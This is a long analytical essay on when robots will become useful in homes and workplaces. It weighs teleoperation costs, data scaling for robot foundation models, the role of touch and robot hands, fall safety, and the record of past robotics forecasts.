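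Simpler robots already need less human help. Brooks's company Robust AI has mobile robots in warehouses and factories across North America, and he says it has no remote operators. Anyone nearby can redirect a robot by grabbing its handlebar, which takes little time. Epoch AI describes a less favourable case. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but many unusual situations required teleoperation. Its robot takes out the rubbish at about a tenth of human speed. At that speed, even one helper per 50 robots adds $5 to the cost of each human-equivalent hour.

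### Why homes may be more forgiving

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Patel in 2025 that robotics will scale faster than self-driving cars did, partly because robots can correct many of their mistakes. Epoch AI says a household robot could be five times slower than a person and still be valuable.

The formula supports Epoch AI on speed. A home has a limited amount of housework, so a slower robot runs for more hours a day. Suppose the chores would take a person one hour a day and the robot lasts five years. The robot does about 1,800 human-equivalent hours of work, whether each takes it one hour or five. If the robot costs $20,000, that comes to about $11 per human-equivalent hour, and if it costs $5,000, less than $3. Speed matters only if the robot can't finish by evening or if the extra running time wears it out.

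The purchase price matters more in a home than in a warehouse. Few households have 22 hours of robot work a day, so most could not get the cost down to RethinkX's 25 cents an hour, even with a perfect robot.

Slowness is easier to excuse than failures. If a robot saves its owner an hour of chores and needs five minutes of attention at the end, the owner still gains 55 minutes. If those five minutes are spread over five interruptions, the owner can't go out. A company could supply remote operators to help instead, but with one operator per robot, the work costs at least as much as a cleaner's unless the operator earns less than the cleaner or works faster through the robot. Brooks sets a stricter standard than Epoch AI's 90%. He says customers must be able to assume that a robot will work every time, or they will start to doubt that it makes their lives better.

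Both standards seem right, but for different chores. A robot can be useful even if it leaves one sock in ten on the floor, but not if it drops one glass in ten. Physical care for elderly people must be far more reliable than either chore. In 2026 Brooks wrote that nobody had a solid demonstration of a robot helping someone get in and out of bed, wash or use the toilet. By his ten-year rule, robots would not reach 99.9% reliability at any of these tasks until after mid-2036. Even at that reliability, a robot that helped someone in or out of bed four times a day would fail about once every eight months.

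## Whether more data and larger models will make robots general

Robots need the most help with objects and rooms that their training data did not cover. Many developers expect to solve this the way language-model developers did, by training larger models on more data. They argue that robot foundation models improve predictably with more data and computing power, that companies can collect enough data, and that the improvement will carry over to new tasks and homes. Robots will become general on this schedule only if all three claims hold.

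### From images to movement

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, illustrates how these models work. As Ai, Amin and colleagues explain in *π0.7* (2026), it has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most belong to a network that Google had already trained on pictures and text. As in π0.5, this network takes in the instruction, the joint positions and the camera images, and π0.7 adds a few seconds of earlier video. A smaller network, the action expert, produces the movement. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps into 50 successive sets of joint positions, which is about one second of motion for most of the company's robots. The robot carries out between a third and a half of that motion before the model computes new positions from fresh images.

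Two other models can help. One writes the next short step, which π0.5 did without a separate model. The other, a world model, generates a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A picture of the gripper on a fridge handle shows how to grip it, a detail missing from the instruction "Open the fridge door."

Training is mostly imitation. In the basic loop Potter (2026) describes in *How to Train Your Robot*, the model gets one moment from a recording of a person and predicts the next movement, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to bring the prediction closer to what the person did. This can go wrong when people do the same thing in different ways. If half of them reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that learns the average will knock the cup over. Physical Intelligence therefore labels recordings with their speed, their quality from 1 to 5, and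 any mistakes. When using the model, engineers ask for quality 5 and no mistakes.

### Where the data come from

Teleoperation produces the data that best fit a robot, because the recordings contain that robot's own movements. But every hour of recording requires a robot and an operator, and Potter reports that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. Operators often can't feel what the gripper is touching, which makes them clumsy at delicate work.

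Wearable devices can collect training data without a robot. The start-up Generalist has people wear pincers that record their hand movements and what they see while they work. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* calls these "data hands". They are cheaper than robots, and people wearing them can work at a more natural speed. Engineers still have to adapt a model trained on this data to a robot's body.

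Ordinary video of people is far more plentiful. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Ken Goldberg objects that video doesn't show the exact motions people make, and that recovering three-dimensional movement from a flat picture is very hard. Developers still use video, usually alongside other data. π0.7's training set, for example, includes video filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task.

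Simulation can give a robot years of practice in a short time. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026) describes a model that played soccer with real robots after more than 140 years of simulated play. Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for running and acrobatics, but says it doesn't seem to work for useful jobs done with the hands.

Finally, robots can collect data while they work, as Waymo's cars and Ambi Robotics' parcel-sorting robots do. Goldberg prefers this approach. He wants engineers to use conventional methods to make a robot good enough to sell, then improve it with the data it collects.

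### What the scaling studies measured

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes one of the largest scaling studies for robots. The company had 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. Its engineers trained copies of a model on different amounts of this data, then trained each copy further on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. They measured prediction error, the difference between the movements the model predicted and the ones people made. More data in the initial training lowered this error on all 16 sets.

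The error followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the amount of data in the initial training, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. The text gives no value for α, the number a forecaster most needs. Halving the error takes 4 times as much data if α is 0.5, 10 times as much if it is 0.3, and about 1,000 times as much if it is 0.1.

Model size also affected how much the extra data helped. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving as the data grew, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Developers are now trying much larger models, and HumanoidMegaHub reports that Amazon runs one with 62 billion parameters on 500 robots.

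Generalist also tested its models on real robots, using evaluators who didn't know which model they were watching. Models with more initial training succeeded more often, even when engineers added only 5.6 hours of data for the tasks being tested. The best results came with the full initial training and more than 550 hours of task data.

Outside evidence also supports broad training. Epoch AI describes a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, which ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. In nearly every case, a broadly trained model, adapted to each task, matched or beat models trained for a single task. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) varied the robot's body instead of the task. They trained one controller on about 1,000 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, and it worked on real robots without further training.

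More data doesn't always help. For π0.7, Ai and colleagues ranked laundry recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the top 30%, 50%, 80% and all of them. The model kept improving as lower-ranked recordings were added if they were labeled for speed and quality, but without labels the extra recordings could make it worse. A forecast based only on hours of data would leave out the effect of labeling.

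### Why a smooth error curve doesn't give a date

Even if α were known, the curve would only show how prediction error falls as data grow, but buyers care whether the robot finishes the job. The table shows how prediction error might relate to the chance of finishing a job of 20 independent steps, if a robot's failure rate per step falls in proportion to its prediction error.

| Failures per step | Jobs finished without a mistake | Data needed if α = 0.5 | Data needed if α = 0.3 |
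|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 36% | 4 times | 10 times |
| 2.5% | 60% | 16 times | 100 times |
| 1.25% | 78% | 64 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.6% | 88% | 256 times | 10,000 times |

Each row halves the failure rate, so the error curve looks equally smooth throughout, but the share of finished jobs rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A modest difference in α changes the data needed for the last row by a factor of 40.

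The assumption behind the table is also doubtful. Prediction error is averaged over every moment of a task, and in most of those moments the arm is moving through air. Failures tend to happen in the few moments when the gripper meets the object. So the average could halve without the robot grasping any better, or hardly change while its grasping improves a great deal.

Testing against recordings also misses how errors can build up when a robot acts by itself. In a recording, the person's hand is always in a sensible place, but a robot's small mistake can move its arm to a position that no recording contains, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. The power law can't continue forever. It would eventually bring the error almost to zero, but people fold the same shirt in different ways, so no model can predict exactly what the next person will do.

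Success can improve much more than prediction error, as Generalist's next model, GEN-1, illustrates. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the company's data grew from 270,000 hours to just over 500,000. With an α of 0.3, that would lower prediction error by about 17%. Generalist reports that average success rose from 64% to 99%, and that a model without the initial training averaged only 19%. These averages match the results for three tasks: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. Each task used only about an hour of robot data.

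The extra data can't explain all of this improvement, because Generalist also changed its training methods, added learning from trial and error, and changed how the model runs on the robot. Nobody could have used the GEN-0 curve to predict the jump. Progress on a particular task can therefore be much faster than the scaling studies suggest. But engineers had trained GEN-1 on each of these tasks, and Generalist says GEN-1 did not reach 99% on other tasks the company tried.

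Any forecast date also depends on how fast data is collected. In 2025 Generalist was collecting about 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, a dataset would take almost nine years to grow from 500,000 hours to 5 million.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read all the text used to train a large language model. Robots have far less training data than that, and he thinks they will need even more than language models do, because moving in the real world is more complex than writing.

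Goldberg's estimate is about right. Language models process text as tokens, each about three-quarters of a word. Someone who read 240 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 17 trillion tokens in 100,000 years. According to Potter, the largest models train on tens of trillions.

The 100,000-year data gap is 877 million hours. Generalist's half a million hours of data come to 57 years. Goldberg points out that eight hours of teleoperation produce only eight hours of data, so 1,000 operators working eight hours a day would need 300 years to close the gap. But 100,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record 2 million hours daily and close it in a little over 14 months.

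The result depends heavily on which body of text is the target. Potter puts GPT-3's training text at 300 billion tokens and cites an Epoch AI estimate of 300 trillion for all good, accessible text. Generalist considers GPT-3, released in 2020, the first model to be commercially useful for some tasks.

| Target | Reading time | At 10,000 hours a week | With 100,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training text | 1,800 years | 30 years | 8 days |
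| Goldberg's estimate | 100,000 years | 1,700 years | 14 months |
| All good, accessible text | 1.8 million years | 30,000 years | 21 years |

A fleet of 100,000 working robots is plausible before 2030 if shipments keep growing, although probably only a minority of the humanoids shipped so far do regular work. The largest technology companies could also afford 877 million hours of teleoperation, which would cost about $22 billion in wages at $25 an hour.

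Collecting varied data is harder than collecting a lot of it. If a tenth of the 55 million robot vacuums from the company Brooks co-founded each run for an hour a day, they complete 877 million hours of work in about five months, but none of that work would teach a robot to fold a towel. Epoch AI reports that Amazon has deployed over a million robots, most of them with limited autonomy. They also repeat a small number of jobs. If only one hour in ten from the fleet of 100,000 taught a model something new, closing the gap would take 12 years.

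Varied training data helps a robot model do new tasks. When Ai and colleagues retrained π0.7 without the 20% of its robot data that had the most varied tasks, it did much worse on new tasks than when they removed a random 20%. This creates a circular problem, because companies need varied data to build a robot that can do varied work, but few customers will buy the robot until it can. Selling home robots with remote operators is one way to address this, because customers pay for some of the labour that produces the data.

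Hours of reading may also be the wrong unit. The AI researcher Yann LeCun notes that a child has taken in a vast amount of visual information by age four, Scientific American reports. Four years at 12 waking hours a day is about 17,500 hours, less than 4% of Generalist's data, yet a four-year-old can pick up almost any toy. The comparison isn't quite fair, because evolution has prepared children's bodies and brains for this. Still, it suggests that a better way of learning could make much of the gap irrelevant. Forecasters can't calculate when someone will find such a method, though they can calculate when a fleet will have collected enough hours.

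### How π0.7 did on new tasks

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in situations that differed from its training data in several ways. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in that data, it followed instructions of three to six steps much better than the company's earlier models. The training recordings also showed people putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and π0.7 was much better than earlier models at doing the reverse when asked.

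The model also managed some short tasks for which the company had collected no robot data, such as scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones. Longer tasks were harder. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), engineers asked the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, and after a few false starts it did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The engineers then used those spoken instructions to train the model that writes the robot's step-by-step instructions, and the robot did about as well without a coach. If this works for most chores, owners could teach a robot a new one by talking to it, which would be much cheaper than hiring operators to record demonstrations.

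In another test, the model folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had no recordings of those arms folding laundry. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced operators who had also never folded shirts with these arms. The model used a different grip from the one in its training data, which suited the larger arms better. A company could therefore collect data with light, cheap arms and use it to run stronger ones. But the model only matched people doing the task for the first time through an awkward machine, and people folding shirts by hand almost never fail.

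Across these experiments, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks and 60% to 80% of the time on new ones. At a 70% success rate, a robot given three new chores would finish all of them about a third of the time (0.7^3 = 34%).

It is also hard to tell how new the tasks were. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related data from a public collection. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say for certain which tasks the model had never seen. They reply that combining familiar pieces in new ways is the skill they want, and that users benefit whether or not a task is new to the model.

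A robot's success at a chore will depend on how much of the chore resembles something in its training data. As the data grow, robots should improve quickly at common chores and more slowly at unusual ones. Their average success rate across many chores could therefore rise for years while they kept failing at the unusual chores that differ from home to home.

Figure's September trial in unfamiliar homes is better evidence that data lead to transfer, because the version without data on human behaviour did far worse. However, Figure ran that test itself, and independent results are rare. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* lists scores from the public benchmark MolmoSpaces. The original π0.5 scored 20.5%, and a version that Multiverse Computing had made 60% smaller scored 30.8%. Multiverse reported both scores and had an interest in the result, but π0.5's low score is still a reason not to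 rely on developers' own tests. The smaller version also runs on a robot computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, which is too little for the original, so a better model doesn't always need a more expensive computer.

### The objections of LeCun and Hurst

Some prominent researchers think this approach is mistaken. According to *Media Monitor*, an October 2026 article in MIT Technology Review reports that today's most advanced robots are highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data. LeCun said at Davos in January that none of the companies building humanoids knows how to make them smart enough to be useful. He argues that the methods that worked for language don't work for robots. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics says the idea that more training data is the answer is fundamentally flawed.

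π0.7 succeeds at most of its new tasks, and Figure's robots finish more than half of theirs, so "highly likely to fail" is too strong to describe the best results from 2026. Hurst may still be right that more data won't take robots from 70% to the reliability customers need. No published scaling study for robots has yet shown success on unfamiliar tasks rising steadily towards 99%, and GEN-1 reached 99% only on tasks it had practised.

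LeCun objects to the kind of model being used. According to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), he considers vision-language-action models, the family that includes π0.7, fundamentally inadequate for physical tasks. He favors robots that predict the consequences of their actions and use those predictions to plan. He has left Meta to start a company, so he has a commercial stake in the argument, as the developers do.

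The developers have partly adopted his approach. π0.7's world model predicts how the scene should look after each step, but π0.7 doesn't compare plans before acting. The predicted images were critical when engineers asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of what its training data showed. They also improved its shirt folding with the industrial arms. Physical Intelligence suggests that future models could think through several ways of doing a task and revise the plan afterwards. If prediction and planning are what robots lack, developers may be able to add them to existing models without starting again.

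Generalist trained GEN-1 from scratch on recordings of physical work instead of starting from a language model, so the objection that language methods don't suit robots applies less to that model. Generalist also says that a later model, GEN-1.5, can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration. If that holds for ordinary chores in unfamiliar homes, it is a strong answer to Goldberg as well, because the robot wouldn't need a recording of every chore in advance.

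Outsiders have had little chance to check such claims. In September 2026, Newman complained in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that robotics had no equivalent of ChatGPT that people could try for themselves. Six weeks later, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets customers run its latest models on their own robots and upload data to adapt the models to their tasks. The most informative results would come from customers who try the models without adapting them, on chores and in homes that the company did not choose.

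## Whether hands and touch are the limit

More data can help a robot learn a task only if the data include the information the task depends on. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, September 2025) argues that most robot data leave out touch, and that humanoid companies will therefore fail to teach their robots to use their hands, however much they spend. This is the most detailed argument for slow progress. If it is right, many of the abilities forecast for 2036 will arrive later, and the price of a capable robot has to include a better hand than anyone now sells.

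### Brooks's argument

Brooks says companies want humanoids that can take over any manual job without anyone rearranging the workplace, so the robots need hands about as good as a person's. He argues that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, that companies don't record touch, and that machine learning works only when engineers capture the right signals.

His evidence on human hands comes from half a century of laboratory work. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long, even though she can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to gentle indentation,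 some to stretching, and some to the faint vibration of an object starting to slip.

Humanoid companies record almost no touch data. Figure said in 2025 that it would teach its robots from everyday first-person video, and Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras. Teleoperation adds little touch data. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who observed that operators usually get no force feedback from the robot's wrists, can do little with its fingers except open and close them, and work to within one to three centimetres, which is good enough for folding a towel.

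The claim about learning rests on three successes: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Engineers carefully prepared the data for these systems, though people often describe them as learning from raw data. Speech systems divide sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods developed for telephone networks. Image networks are modelled on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, and language models receive text already split into tokens. Brooks points out that people have long known how to record sounds and pictures and play them back, but have no such technology for touch.

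He also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. Most learn to choose each movement from their current sensor readings, while people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He concluded that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

### Doubts about the match test

The match video is weaker evidence than it looks. A manipulation researcher, commenting on the essay under the name Oliver, noted that the woman had relied on touch all her life, yet needed only about 20 extra seconds to find a way to manage without it. With practice she might have become nearly as fast as before. Oliver's laboratory has also built robot hands from soft materials that handle objects for long periods without sensors.

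Another reader brought up Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch can reach into a bag and pick out the right object by feel. His reply is fair, but it narrows the argument from dexterity in general to particular tasks.

The history of machine learning also doesn't fully support Brooks's argument. It shows that well-prepared data helped, but not that a machine needs the same signals as a person. Language models are an awkward example for him because, as he acknowledges, researchers had expected them to need some experience of the physical world, and they became fluent without it. In his replies, he narrowed the claim to learning from ordinary colour cameras alone, which he thought Figure and Tesla were promising.

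Figure's September trial is partial evidence against even the narrower claim, because pretraining on human behaviour helped its robots a great deal. But the trial's tasks were tidying, folding towels and making beds, which require little sense of touch.

### Putting a person in control

Teleoperation is a more direct test, as it was with Tau's cleaning robots. If a person can do a task by steering a robot, the robot's body is good enough for that task. Operators feel little or nothing through most robots, so a success also shows that someone with enough skill can do the task mainly by sight.

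People have been steering household robots through chores for almost twenty years. Stanford's *The making of PR1 (aka “Rosie”)* lists videos of an early two-armed robot unloading a dishwasher, bringing a beer and, with a person steering it, cleaning up a room. MIT Technology Review's *Teleoperated Design Revealed for Assistant Robots* (2009) describes a cleaning robot that a group called Readybot showed at about the same time. It did some of its work alone and called a remote operator for difficult things, such as a cabinet door.

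The PR1's successor, the PR2, had two seven-jointed arms with two-jawed grippers. KALW (2012), a San Francisco radio station, put its value at $400,000. The robot could fold towels by itself, but when KALW visited its maker, Willow Garage, staff gave up on one demonstration after 40 minutes.

By 2024, students at Stanford had built a two-armed wheeled robot called Mobile ALOHA from about $30,000 of parts, including around $10,000 for the operator's controls and a laptop. With a person controlling it, the robot vacuumed, made coffee, emptied a dishwasher, made a bed, and washed, dried, folded and hung up laundry. 1X now sells its operator-controlled NEO for $20,000. Arms have become even cheaper. TechNode's *Unitree launches a seven-axis dexterous arm starting at RMB9,900* (2026) describes one that starts at about $1,400.

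A robot body that a person can steer through housework therefore costs roughly a twentieth of what it did in 2012. Over the same period, P has stayed infinite for making a bed in an unfamiliar home, nine times in ten, with nobody steering. This is strong evidence that control has been the main obstacle to robots doing ordinary housework.

The test doesn't measure how long the work takes. Willow Garage also let online workers steer its robots, and a former engineer told IEEE Spectrum that moving the arm with a mouse was so hard that people might spend five hours on one task. A short demonstration also doesn't show whether the arms can lift a heavy load, how soon the joints wear out, or how many hours a day the robot can run. A failed attempt is hard to interpret because the operator's controls or a slow connection may have caused it.

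Brooks could also object that operators have a lifetime of experience with touch. A person who sees a gripper close on a ripe tomato knows roughly how much force would damage it. Software that has learned only from video may not, even if it controls the same robot.

### Seeing force

Some robots make up for a lack of touch by using cameras to judge force. Holson, whose criticisms Brooks had quoted, set humanoids fifteen challenges that an eight-year-old could do, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. He explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that Physical Intelligence and Sunday Robotics put a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers. When the robot spreads peanut butter, it judges the force from how much the knife bends and the bread squashes. Holson said this worked far better than he had expected.

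This is good evidence against the idea that precise work always needs touch sensors. It is weaker evidence about work in unfamiliar places because, as Epoch AI warns, demonstrations rarely test whether skills transfer. Judging force by sight also fails when the wrist camera can't see the contact, such as inside a pocket or behind the cables in a computer case.

### Touch recordings in 2025 and 2026

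Brooks was right that touch data were scarce when he wrote. Three months later, *OPENTOUCH* (2025) presented 5.1 hours of recordings, the first to combine touch across the whole hand with video and hand position in everyday settings. By October 2026, Chen, Lin and colleagues had 1,000 hours from 32 people wearing gloves with 460 pressure-sensing points per hand (*Spark-0*, 2026). *TacClaw-Infinity* (2026) describes more than 10,000 hours from a handheld gripper with touch sensors in its fingertips. That is still only about 2% of the half a million hours Generalist has collected, mostly without the same emphasis on touch.

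Chen and colleagues used their recordings to test whether touch data can help train a robot that has no touch sensors. They trained their model to predict, from the head camera's picture, where the hands were touching something. They then removed that part of the training system and ran the model on vision alone. It succeeded 71.7% of the time on a set of simulated humanoid tasks, compared with 52.5% for a model trained with the same data and computing power but without the touch recordings.

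This result supports Brooks on training, because the touch recordings taught the model something that video did not. But it also suggests that a company could put the sensors on the people who collect its data and still sell robots with cheap hands. In five real tasks that involved a lot of contact, such as inserting and packing objects, the robot had touch sensing too. Keeping touch in the training data raised success on these tasks from 44% to just 52%.

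A larger study found bigger gains on real robots. Touch research had lagged partly because each type of sensor produces readings in its own format, so developers couldn't combine their data. In *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation*, Han, Peng and colleagues (2026) mapped the readings from several sensors to matching positions on a standard fingertip. They trained a small network, LingBot-Touch, on 5,000 hours of these readings, two thirds of them from gloves. It learned to predict a compact description of hidden parts of each recording from the rest.

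They then added the network to four existing robot models, including π0.5, and tested them on 26 two-armed tasks. Success rates rose by 14 to 26 percentage points. Giving the same models raw touch readings produced at most about half that gain, which is good evidence for Brooks's view that how the data is prepared matters. Touch made an even larger difference when robots learned by trial and error in simulation. Across twelve tasks, they succeeded 69% of the time with LingBot-Touch, 46% with a touch network built for the task, and 21% with no touch.

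More data also made the network better at measuring contact. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 5,000 hours cut its error in estimating fingertip force on one robot hand from 1.68 to 0.81 newtons. The network also worked on a hand whose sensors were not in the training data, although less accurately on most measures.

Matching the density of human touch receptors may not be a serious barrier for robots. The Sharpa hand that Han and colleagues used has a camera inside each fingertip that measures how the surface deforms at 57,600 points, while a human fingertip has about 1,000 receptors. They reduced these measurements to 96 points before giving them to the model. Speed may be a bigger problem. The sensor takes 30 readings a second, so it can only capture vibrations of up to 15 cycles a second, but human skin detects much faster ones when an object slips.

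### What a robot hand costs and how long it lasts

Robot hands already have enough joints. Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026) says a human hand has 20 to 22 independent movements. At a Shanghai exhibition in July, Linker Robotics showed a 740-gram hand with 20 joints, each with its own drive unit, and another company showed one with 38 independent movements. Many of the hands there also had touch sensors. The XHAND 1 PRO has 21 powered joints and 18 sensors that can detect a force of a hundredth of a newton, about the weight of a one-gram object.

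Durability is a more serious problem. In National Business Daily's *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月* (2026), Zhang Zhengtao, who chairs a company that makes robot hands, says that a touch-equipped hand with many joints lasts a few weeks to three months in continuous factory work. He says such a hand costs from over 100,000 to several hundred thousand yuan. Even the low end, about $15,000, is more than the price of a whole Unitree G1.

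At that rate, wear alone would make the work uneconomic. A hand that costs 150,000 yuan ($21,600) and lasts two months at 20 hours a day costs $18 an hour. Two hands cost $36 an hour, or $72 for the work a person does in an hour if the robot is half as fast. To bring that down to $2, a pair would need to cost around $2,000 and last 2,000 hours.

Many of these hands pull the fingers with cords that work like tendons, and the cords lose tension. Zhang's company says an owner can replace the cords in its new hand in three minutes at almost no cost. If the cords are what usually fails, replacing them might keep the hand working much longer, but the company hasn't yet shown this in a factory.

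Hand prices are falling fast, but the savings have not extended as easily to precision parts, according to *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half* (Liao, 2026). Chen Yidong of the hand maker Zhaowei expects hands to settle at 10% to 15% of a robot's hardware cost (Gasgoo, *Interview with Zhaowei's Chen Yidong*, 2026). For a robot with $10,000 of hardware, that would be $1,000 to $1,500. But *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* (Wang, 2026) finds that makers have yet to show that many-fingered hands can do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost. Simple grippers still suffice for sorting standard parts and loading machines.

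Even a perfect hand would not be enough by itself. Zhang says that the industry has no mature way to control a hand with 20 or 30 independent movements, and that there are only tens of thousands of public recordings of real robot hands doing fine work.

### When a full-size robot falls

Brooks's second argument is about walking. People have springy tendons that store energy from one step and return it in the next. Most humanoids are stiff, and when they start to lose their balance, powerful motors move the legs quickly to recover. If that fails, the robot falls with its legs moving fast. A reader suggested cutting the power during a fall, but Brooks replied that the moving limbs would keep their energy, like a falling axe.

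Small humanoids are a misleading guide to this danger. If a robot's proportions stay the same, its mass grows with the cube of its height, so a robot twice as tall is eight times as heavy. Its limbs carry eight times the energy at the same speed. A fall releases 16 times the energy, because the heavier body also falls from twice the height. For example, a 60-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up can release about 530 joules when it falls, while an exact half-size copy can release only about 33.

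Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. He expects regulators to keep such robots out of areas with people until someone designs a safer one. Agility Robotics replied that factories can fence robots off in the meantime, and that 24 months was a conservative estimate for when an industrial humanoid could safely leave its enclosure. Forecasters can check that estimate around the end of 2027.

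Robots can't be fenced off in homes, and falls are harder to prevent there. Korn Ferry's *The Robot Revolution* (2026) lists weight, battery life and unpredictable surroundings among the reasons humanoids struggle to stay upright in homes. But few chores need legs. Holson favours a wheeled base with arms and a head, and Mobile ALOHA and Physical Intelligence's household robot both have wheels. A wheeled robot can still crush a finger or drop a pan, but it doesn't collapse when it loses power. The safety argument therefore matters most for homes with stairs, and for jobs such as helping someone out of bed, where the robot must be strong and work close to the person.

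### Which forecasts depend on touch

Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg, two researchers at Physical Intelligence, take the opposite view to Brooks. Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* summarises their position: a lack of intelligence, rather than hardware limits, has held robots back. The table compares what each view implies for four forecasts.

| Forecast | If robots need rich touch | If cameras and simple sensors are enough |
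|---|---|---|
| Tidying rooms, making beds, folding towels | Little change, since people already do these through simple grippers | The date depends on software and reliability |
| Wiring a computer, fastening buttons, finding things by feel | Probably after 2036 at household prices | Possible by 2036, perhaps on hardware already sold |
| Price of a robot for fine work | Includes touch-equipped hands and frequent replacements | Close to the price of today's cheaper bodies |
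| Speed of spread after a breakthrough | Years, while factories build new hands | Months for robots that can download the software |

The strongest disagreement is over forecasts that cover every household chore. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence gave 2030 as his median date for robots that run a home entirely by themselves. That date would be hard to meet if robots needed new hands for even a tenth of the chores. Even if Brooks is right, a forecast for clean floors, made beds and folded towels could stay almost the same.

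In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR thinks that poor software is the bigger obstacle, but wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. The answer could settle part of the question. If someone could, the remaining problem with hands would be cost, which makers can reduce with volume. Investors are already funding many attempts. By Gasgoo's count, hand companies raised over 30 billion yuan (about $4.3 billion) in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

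The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks durability and repair matter more than hands. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out won't pay for itself, however good its hands are. He also thinks that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the things they handle, for example by fitting machines with bigger knobs. Factories could do that more easily than households, which would have to replace their buttons, zips and jar lids.

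## How earlier ten- and twenty-year forecasts turned out

Brooks and the robot developers disagree about how soon robots will have useful hands, and neither side can prove its dates. People have been predicting when robots will gain particular skills for decades, and many of the predicted dates have passed, so one way to judge such forecasts is to check how the older ones turned out.

### A bet about cleaning a house

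In January 1991 Josh Storrs Hall, a member of an email list about nanotechnology, offered Robin Hanson a bet. Hall thought that by January 1, 2010 a robot would be able to clean an ordinary house, including vacuuming, dusting and scrubbing the bathroom fixtures. He would pay Hanson $100 if no such robot existed by then and collect $50 if one did. At those odds, Hanson should have accepted if he thought the chance of such a robot existing by then was below two thirds.

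Hanson recalls in *I Was Wrong* that he put the chance between 20% and 80%, so he turned down the bet, which he would have won. Almost 17 years after the deadline, robots vacuum floors by themselves, but Tau's humanoids still need a human operator to clean a home.

Hanson blames his mistake on having talked mostly to other young researchers. He had worked in AI for seven years, while people with twenty years in the field tended to report slow progress. He later guessed that robots were at least two decades from doing over half the cleaning in over half of American homes. One reader objected that dishwashers and washing machines should count as robots, and that altering a house is still an easier way to save work than making robots smarter. If so, forecasters who wait for a robot to do a chore may overlook a simpler machine that makes the chore unnecessary.

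### The roadmaps of 2009 and 2013

In May 2009 a group of 140 American experts published a national robotics roadmap. The Computing Research Association's *U.S. Lags Globally in Robotics Development* (2009) said that robots could become as common as computers in daily American life within a decade. The association's *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2009) allowed "a decade or two" for robots to change daily life at least as much as the internet had. Robots were not as common as computers by 2019, and they would have to make extraordinary progress in the next three years to change daily life that much by 2029.

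The staged goals are easier to score. *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013), an updated edition, sets them at five, ten and fifteen years. Its driving and assembly goals appear in almost the same words on an unsigned web page, *Adaptable and Reconfigurable Robotics Assembly* (2011), and probably date from 2009. The table counts from 2013, which gives these goals extra time.

| Skill | By 2018 | By 2023 | By 2028 | Position by late 2026 |
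|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | In any modern town with clearly lit and marked roads, as safely as a person | In any city, on unpaved roads and sometimes off-road | Anywhere people can drive | Waymo's taxis work in about 15 cities |
| Hands | Simple hands that grip firmly | Hands with ten or more joints and limited dexterity | Hands with almost human touch that can handle what factory workers handle | Simple grippers work in warehouses; complex hands wear out within months |
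| Setting up a basic assembly line for a new product | Under 24 hours | One eight-hour shift | One hour | Set-up time was still an obstacle for smaller firms in 2020 |

Robot hands have come closer to the goals for sensing than to those for skill. The best robot fingertips already measure touch at far more points than a human fingertip does, two years ahead of the 2028 target date. But no company has shown that hands with such fingertips can do a factory worker's job for long.

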